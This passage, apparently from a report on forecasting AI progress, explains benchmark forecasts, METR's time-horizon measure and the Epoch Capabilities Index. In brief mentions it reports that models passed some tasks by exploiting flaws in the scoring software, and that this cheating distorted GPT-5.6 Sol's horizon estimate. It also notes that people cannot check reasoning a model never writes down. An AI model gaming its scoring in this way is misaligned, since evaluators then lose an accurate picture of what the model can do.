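Steinhardt then published his own predictions for June 2023, along with his reasoning. *AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th. He had correctly expected progress from larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, but he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. He also forgot that the next record on MATH might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva,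 which is what happened. His forecast worked well partly because some of these errors offset each other.

### Predicting the next record

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for a statistical pattern in how records improve. A single benchmark rarely has more than about a dozen record improvements, so they first studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Across 1,731 records in 25 categories, improvements shrank according to a power law as records accumulated.

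They then applied a similar model to machine learning benchmarks with data up to November 2021. For the t-th record on benchmark c,

ln(gain) = α_c + β ln t + ε

The gain is the fall in the log-odds of the error rate, and ε is random variation. Each benchmark has its own α_c, which sets the typical size of its improvements. In this random-effects model, the values of α_c come from a shared bell curve, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also uses data from the others.

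Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to 254 benchmarks without the last improvement on each, then used the model to predict that improvement. The average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a baseline that always predicted no improvement. This baseline was easy to beat because every left-out result was a new record, so its prediction was always wrong. The test also did not measure how well the model predicts when the next record will come.

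The fitted β was about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement roughly a quarter the size of the first. Because β is above −1, the total improvement has no limit and the predicted error rate falls towards zero, whereas below −1 the improvements would shrink so quickly that their total would approach a limit. Erdil and Sevilla therefore concluded that benchmarks were far from saturation, although they expected progress to slow as error rates neared the minimum set by flawed or ambiguous questions.

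Within a few years, models had saturated many of the best-known benchmarks. The best MATH score was 6.9% in 2021, and models later scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset. MMLU also became too easy. The conclusion reasonably described the records up to 2021, which showed no slowdown near a ceiling. But the distance to the ceiling was measured in number of records, and a few very large improvements can cover it quickly.

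The model did allow for such jumps. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the study, says that about one in 50 improvements should be more than ten times the size of recent ones. Minerva's gain on MATH was about 12 times the model's typical first improvement. Under the model's fitted values, a jump that large has a probability of between 1% and 2%. The model could not have been used to predict that the jump would happen on MATH.

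### Averages and individual tasks

David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated benchmark scores from training compute instead of dates in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He used 11 families of language models whose training compute covered five orders of magnitude. He fitted curves to smaller models and tested them by predicting the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute.

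The predictions missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, by about 6 percentage points on average. They missed scores on individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection by about 18 points. Models may improve gradually on some tasks but fail others until they reach a certain size and then improve suddenly. These sudden improvements happen at different sizes for different tasks, so averaging the scores partly evens them out.

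Steinhardt's contest only partly supports the idea that an average over many tasks is easier to forecast than a single task. The forecast for MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, missed by 10 points, while the forecast for MATH missed by 38. However, forecasters came within 4 points on the video and altered-picture benchmarks, which each measured a single skill. A narrow task can be easy to forecast if nobody finds a much better method during the forecast period, and the forecast for an average can miss if a new method improves many tasks at once.

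Forecasters who predict scores from compute also need to know how much compute developers will use. The relationship between compute and scores can change when developers adopt new methods, as it did with reasoning models from late 2024.

### Did forecasters expect too little?

Cotra's efficiency assumption and the forecasts for MATH and MMLU all underestimated the speed of progress. So did forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, which included AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The superforecasters initially gave a 95th percentile of only 55% for the best MATH score in 2024, a level the actual record passed in 2023. They had not taken Minerva into account, and raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts did better, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

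The errors went in both directions. In Steinhardt's contest, progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast, and a year later he slightly overestimated the MATH score. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Many of the best-known errors concern the same sudden improvement in mathematics, so they aren't independent evidence of a general bias.

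Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. The larger errors were still underestimates, but none was close to the 38-point error on MATH.

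## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizon, from 2025

Most of the benchmark forecasts described so far predicted a percentage score on a single test. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which instead rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3.

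METR's time-horizon chart is among the most influential charts of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how AI researchers and investors study it for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and how OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest horizon. METR had only about 30 staff in April 2026. Private philanthropies pay for most of its work, and AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

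### From tasks to a trend line

No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR solved this by combining three sets of tasks and putting them on one scale, based on how long the tasks take humans.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine learning research problems from a set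 called RE-Bench, and METR rates each at eight hours.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

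Each model then tried each task about eight times, with a harness that let it use tools. Software scored the results, and METR converted partial scores into success or failure using human performance as the threshold. For each model, METR fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length. METR gave less weight to tasks that come in many similar versions, so nine versions of one task together count three times as much as a single task, rather than nine.

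The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of this horizon against release date for the record-setting models and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time of 207 days. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random samples of the tasks and runs, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

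### What the curve implies for one model

The formula for the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, h the 50% horizon, t the length of the task and b the slope. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. A larger b means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine b. For p to be 80%, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. The difference between log₂ 289 and log₂ 27 is 3.42, so b is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41.

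The formula then gives the expected success rate for any task length. For a one-hour task, log₂ 289 − log₂ 60 is 2.27. Multiplying by 0.405 gives 0.92, so p is about 71%. The same calculation gives 92% for a four-minute task and 43% for an eight-hour one. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a third.

A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was nearly elevenfold. The two kinds of horizon had almost the same doubling time, though, at 204 and 207 days. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. Taken literally, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of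 about seven seconds.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be far from even. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler curve, in which a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task's human length. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. This would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The typical gap between the two horizons is four- to sixfold, which is also larger than the roughly threefold gap this curve implies. One likely reason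 is that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, so models fail some short tasks that are hard for them.

### Readings and revisions

These are METR's 50% horizons for some of the best models of their time:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
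| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026. To build it, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

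The new suite left the long-run doubling time unchanged but shortened the recent ones:

| Period | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Agreement in the first row is weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust, because METR reused the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

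*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on problems and reward correct solutions. Developers could increase this training quickly because it started as a small part of their compute budgets. The analysis forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of those budgets.

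On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. Such a penalty usually flattens the curve. If a model has solved most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Only the last two rows of the table of readings include this correction. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has at least three possible values: 289 minutes on the original suite, 320 minutes on the enlarged one, and perhaps as little as 256 minutes after the correction. Comparing the 289-minute figure with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would mix the effects of changing the model, the tasks and the method.

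The longer horizons reflect changes in how models work. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in 2. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which caused 16 of its failures, although the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

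### Why the measure reached its limit

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, so a few results can shift the estimate a lot. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from the lower limit to the upper would take about 11 months. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the data could not show whether progress had sped up that much. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

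Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating made the next estimate even harder to interpret. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review and decide how to score. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year of progress at the recent rate, and METR did not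 consider any of the figures robust.

More long tasks would help, but timing them takes many hours of expert work. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. At that rate, timing three successful completions of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts and up to 240 hours.

### How reliable are the human times?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people. The longer tasks with human timings did average only three or four successful attempts each, and most of the people who made them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The data are even weaker for tasks of eight hours or more, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 in its enlarged suite and estimated the rest.

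A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure it. On a small set of real jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, because the contractors didn't know the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the project. METR accepts this and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

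Errors in human times do less damage to the doubling time. If every task really takes people k times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also k times as long. On a logarithmic scale,

log(kh) = log k + log h

so the whole trend line moves up or down by the same amount and its slope stays the same. The same reasoning applies if METR happened to choose tasks that were unusually easy for models, since that would raise all the horizons together. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

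In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculations with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which supports METR's estimate, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR had timed only the people who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

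The argument fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. Only recent models can do them, so the recent horizons would be too short and the measured doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Is length a good measure of difficulty?

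In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed. He objected to measuring difficulty by human time, since what is hard for people can be very different from what is hard for a computer. A calculator multiplies two large numbers instantly, while language models fail some puzzles that people solve at a glance.

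METR found that length does predict success on its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 solved nearly all the tasks that take people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. METR thinks this is because models struggle more with stringing steps together than with single steps. Across the whole suite, the logarithm of the time people take accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. This is good evidence for software tasks like METR's, but it doesn't answer Marcus's objection for other kinds of work.

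Even on METR's tasks, difficulty rises unevenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

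This makes part of the trend look faster than the underlying improvement, but it can't explain why horizons have grown faster recently. On the readings Lee gives, the best models took about 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly across the easy stretch. They took only about 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours, an 18-fold increase across a harder stretch.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight trend line follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR mostly adds models it expects to set records, and each solves a few more tasks than the last, which the logistic curve converts into a longer horizon. This is partly true. Suppose a suite had tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. Each doubling of the horizon would then correspond to solving about another 6% of the tasks, so a steady rise in the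 share of tasks solved would appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

But the method doesn't guarantee that scores will rise steadily. If developers had run out of improvements in 2024, the line would have gone flat, and if each generation had gained less than the one before, it would have bent downwards. METR also fitted straight-line and hyperbolic growth to the horizons up to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better. A fair conclusion is that the horizon contains the same information as a score on the suite, in units that are easier to interpret and that allow METR to add harder tasks.

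A more troubling part of the objection is that developers try to improve their models on this type of task. Any task that software can score can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning, so horizons could grow faster on METR's tasks than on work that software can't score.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a scoring program. Most of them don't involve other people, limited resources or any penalty for a mistake along the way. Lee points out that people at work often have to figure out what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Witkin thinks these differences are so large that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers.

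Kwa and colleagues tested this objection by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, the test covered only a narrow range of messiness, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

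METR later had models' output judged as a whole, the way a colleague would judge it, and success rates dropped substantially. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unusable because it lacks documentation or doesn't fit the rest of the project.

Company data point in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on the company's own two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

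### Horizons in other fields and on other scales

The same method works for any set of tasks with human completion times. When Kwa and colleagues applied it to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. The difference may come from SWE-bench's human times, which engineers estimated by imagining they already knew the code. These estimates seem to be especially low for the easiest tasks, which makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were and the trend look steeper.

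METR later compared several other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a single "AI time horizon" for all work would mean little.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In May 2026, the newest models were above its earlier trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 128 days) for METR's 80% horizons, close to the 131 days METR found for its 50% horizons since 2023.

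Horizons also depend on whether a model may write out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. This matters for safety because people can't check reasoning that a model never writes down. The 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and AISI got about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The paper's team had predicted from data up to April 2026 that such horizons would reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade. But Astra solved almost all of the team's tasks, so the paper's estimate has the same weakness as METR's longest horizons.

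In 2026 METR also tried measuring in dollars instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The first test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain. At $150 an hour, each such gain would cost roughly $2,500.

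METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure counts partial progress and, unlike a time horizon, includes the cost of running the model. So far it covers only one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, partly because contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

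### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR's November 2026 update addresses both the shortage of long tasks and the complaint that the tasks are too tidy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could help speed up AI research. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

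In one new task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use to test AI. METR's researchers scored the proposals and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results, though he thought much more work was needed.

These results are more direct evidence than the messiness scores because people judged the evaluation designs, which no program could have done. But they depend on the taste of a few specialists at one organisation. The longer tasks also bring back an older problem, since METR has to estimate how long they would take people, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a time horizon by one doubling.

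## Combining benchmarks into one index: the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2025

METR built its scale by timing people, which becomes very expensive once tasks take days. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses existing test scores. Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper cited earlier for its estimate of algorithmic efficiency. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the research.

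### The model behind the index

The method gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve described earlier, with a slope added. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. A benchmark with a large slope, a, covers a narrow range of capability, so scores rise quickly once models get close to its difficulty.

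METR's curve for a single model has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of task length in place of D. METR bases difficulty on how long people take to complete each task, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it from the models' scores. Exam designers use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

Take two tests with a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3:

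| Capability of the model | Score on the easy test (D = 0) | Score on the hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Gain | 22 points | 38 points |

The same gain of two units looks much larger on the hard test, because the easy test was already close to its maximum.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model took only the easy test and scored 73%, and another took only the hard test and scored 50%. Until someone knows how much harder the second test is, these scores don't show which model is better. Now a third model takes both tests and scores 88% and 27%. Written in log-odds, the equation becomes

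ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

With a slope of 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the two difficulties are 3 units apart. The first model is 1 unit above the easy test and the second is level with the hard one, so the second model is 2 units more capable than the first.

With real data the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores and got very similar results when they varied this rule.

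The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability C and difficulty D leaves C − D the same, and doubling them while halving every slope a leaves a(C − D) the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a 2019 test of common sense called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

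The ECI has two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version calculates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its range, with a 90% interval around it. A model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

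The calculation does not use release dates, training compute or developers' names, so it does not assume that capability rises steadily over time. Anthropic has since built its own version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models.

Differences in slope help explain why some benchmarks saturate so much faster than others. Epoch AI gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. AI progress would therefore look much faster if measured by ARC-AGI alone than by WeirdML alone.

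To give the scale a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. A simpler rule, from Epoch AI's *FAQ*, is that a gain of 5 ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The close fit is only moderate evidence that the two scales measure the same thing, because both rise with release date, and quantities that rise over the same years tend to correlate.

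### Who has held the record

These models had the highest ECI when they came out, according to the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Company | Released | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
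| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
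| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | still leading on 1 September |

The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis of these leads by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder takes this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer, but in 8 of the 17 changes OpenAI replaced its own model.

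The length of a lead is also a poor measure of speed, because it depends on how companies time their releases. For example, a company that releases one large improvement in four steps creates four short leads.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's researchers have fitted several kinds of trend line to the record-setting models, and the results are not interchangeable:

| What they fitted | Period | Result |
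|---|---|---|
| One straight line, in the paper's units | To late 2025 | 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points |
| A line with one bend, in the paper's units | To late 2025 | 0.35 units a year, then 0.69 from April 2024 |
| A line with one bend, in ECI points | December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year, then 15.5 from 8 April 2024 |
| A line with one bend, through the logarithm of METR's time horizon | To late 2025 | 40% faster from October 2024 |
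| Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, in ECI points | From March 2023 and from September 2024 | 6 and 14 points a year |

The single straight line averages over the whole period, so it can't show a change of pace. For the third row, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that fitted best. The bent line fitted the data better than the straight one by two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the record-setting models, the bent line fitted better in 90% of them by one criterion and about 80% by the other. There were only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve would fit as well as a sudden bend.

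The April 2024 date is puzzling if reasoning models caused the acceleration, since OpenAI didn't release the first ones until that September. The fitting method probably explains most of the gap. The best score jumped from 130.0 to 136.6 points when o1-mini arrived, but the two halves of the fitted line have to meet. The line therefore gets closer to the jump by getting steeper earlier. The interval for the date is more than a year wide in any case, so the data don't support a precise date.

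*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a later Epoch AI study, compared how well several curves fit four measures, using data from 2023 onward. The ECI, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index made from mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Two separate lines described the first three measures best, with a one-off jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models and then growth two to three times as fast.

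The figures of 6 and 14 points a year compare two types of model whose release dates partly overlap, rather than the periods before and after a date. The line for non-reasoning models runs to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers had begun to focus on reasoning models by then, so the line may underestimate how fast AI would have improved without them. Epoch AI still gave the rate for reasoning models as 14 points a year on 5 November 2026.

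Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in METR's data than in the ECI, 40% compared with about 90%. These percentages are comparable only if each ECI point adds the same amount to the logarithm of the time horizon. The METR figure also depends on how the trend is fitted. Ho and colleagues note that METR's doubling times, seven months over the long run and four months in 2024, imply a 75% acceleration.

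The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the best score rose from 109 points in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That is about 13 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. Over the next 13 months, the best score rose by less than 2 points. The earlier rate of 8.3 points a year averages a fast year and a very slow one, so part of the acceleration may be a recovery from the slow period after GPT-4, an unusually strong model. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this, since the 90% interval for the leading model of December 2021 runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change much without the models from before 2023, but leaving them out also removes the fast year from the comparison.

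Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects an acceleration by generating artificial data in which they knew whether one had occurred. The method counts an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor. When all models began to improve twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two to three months. But when the rate of improvement had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

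An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that a real doubling always sets off the alarm. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag periods for closer study. On the real data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2 they had set.

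### What the index favours and leaves out

A single number works best if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything else, which is largely true of language models. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' statistical model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

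The ECI can't represent such differences, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model may therefore score low even if it is excellent in its own field. The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. The paper's set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and contains few tests that resemble ordinary paid work. Splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering both would also make it count roughly twice, although the questions and answers were the same.

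Some of the scores come from the models' developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI adds scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. It can't correct for developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it warns that the index may overestimate such models.

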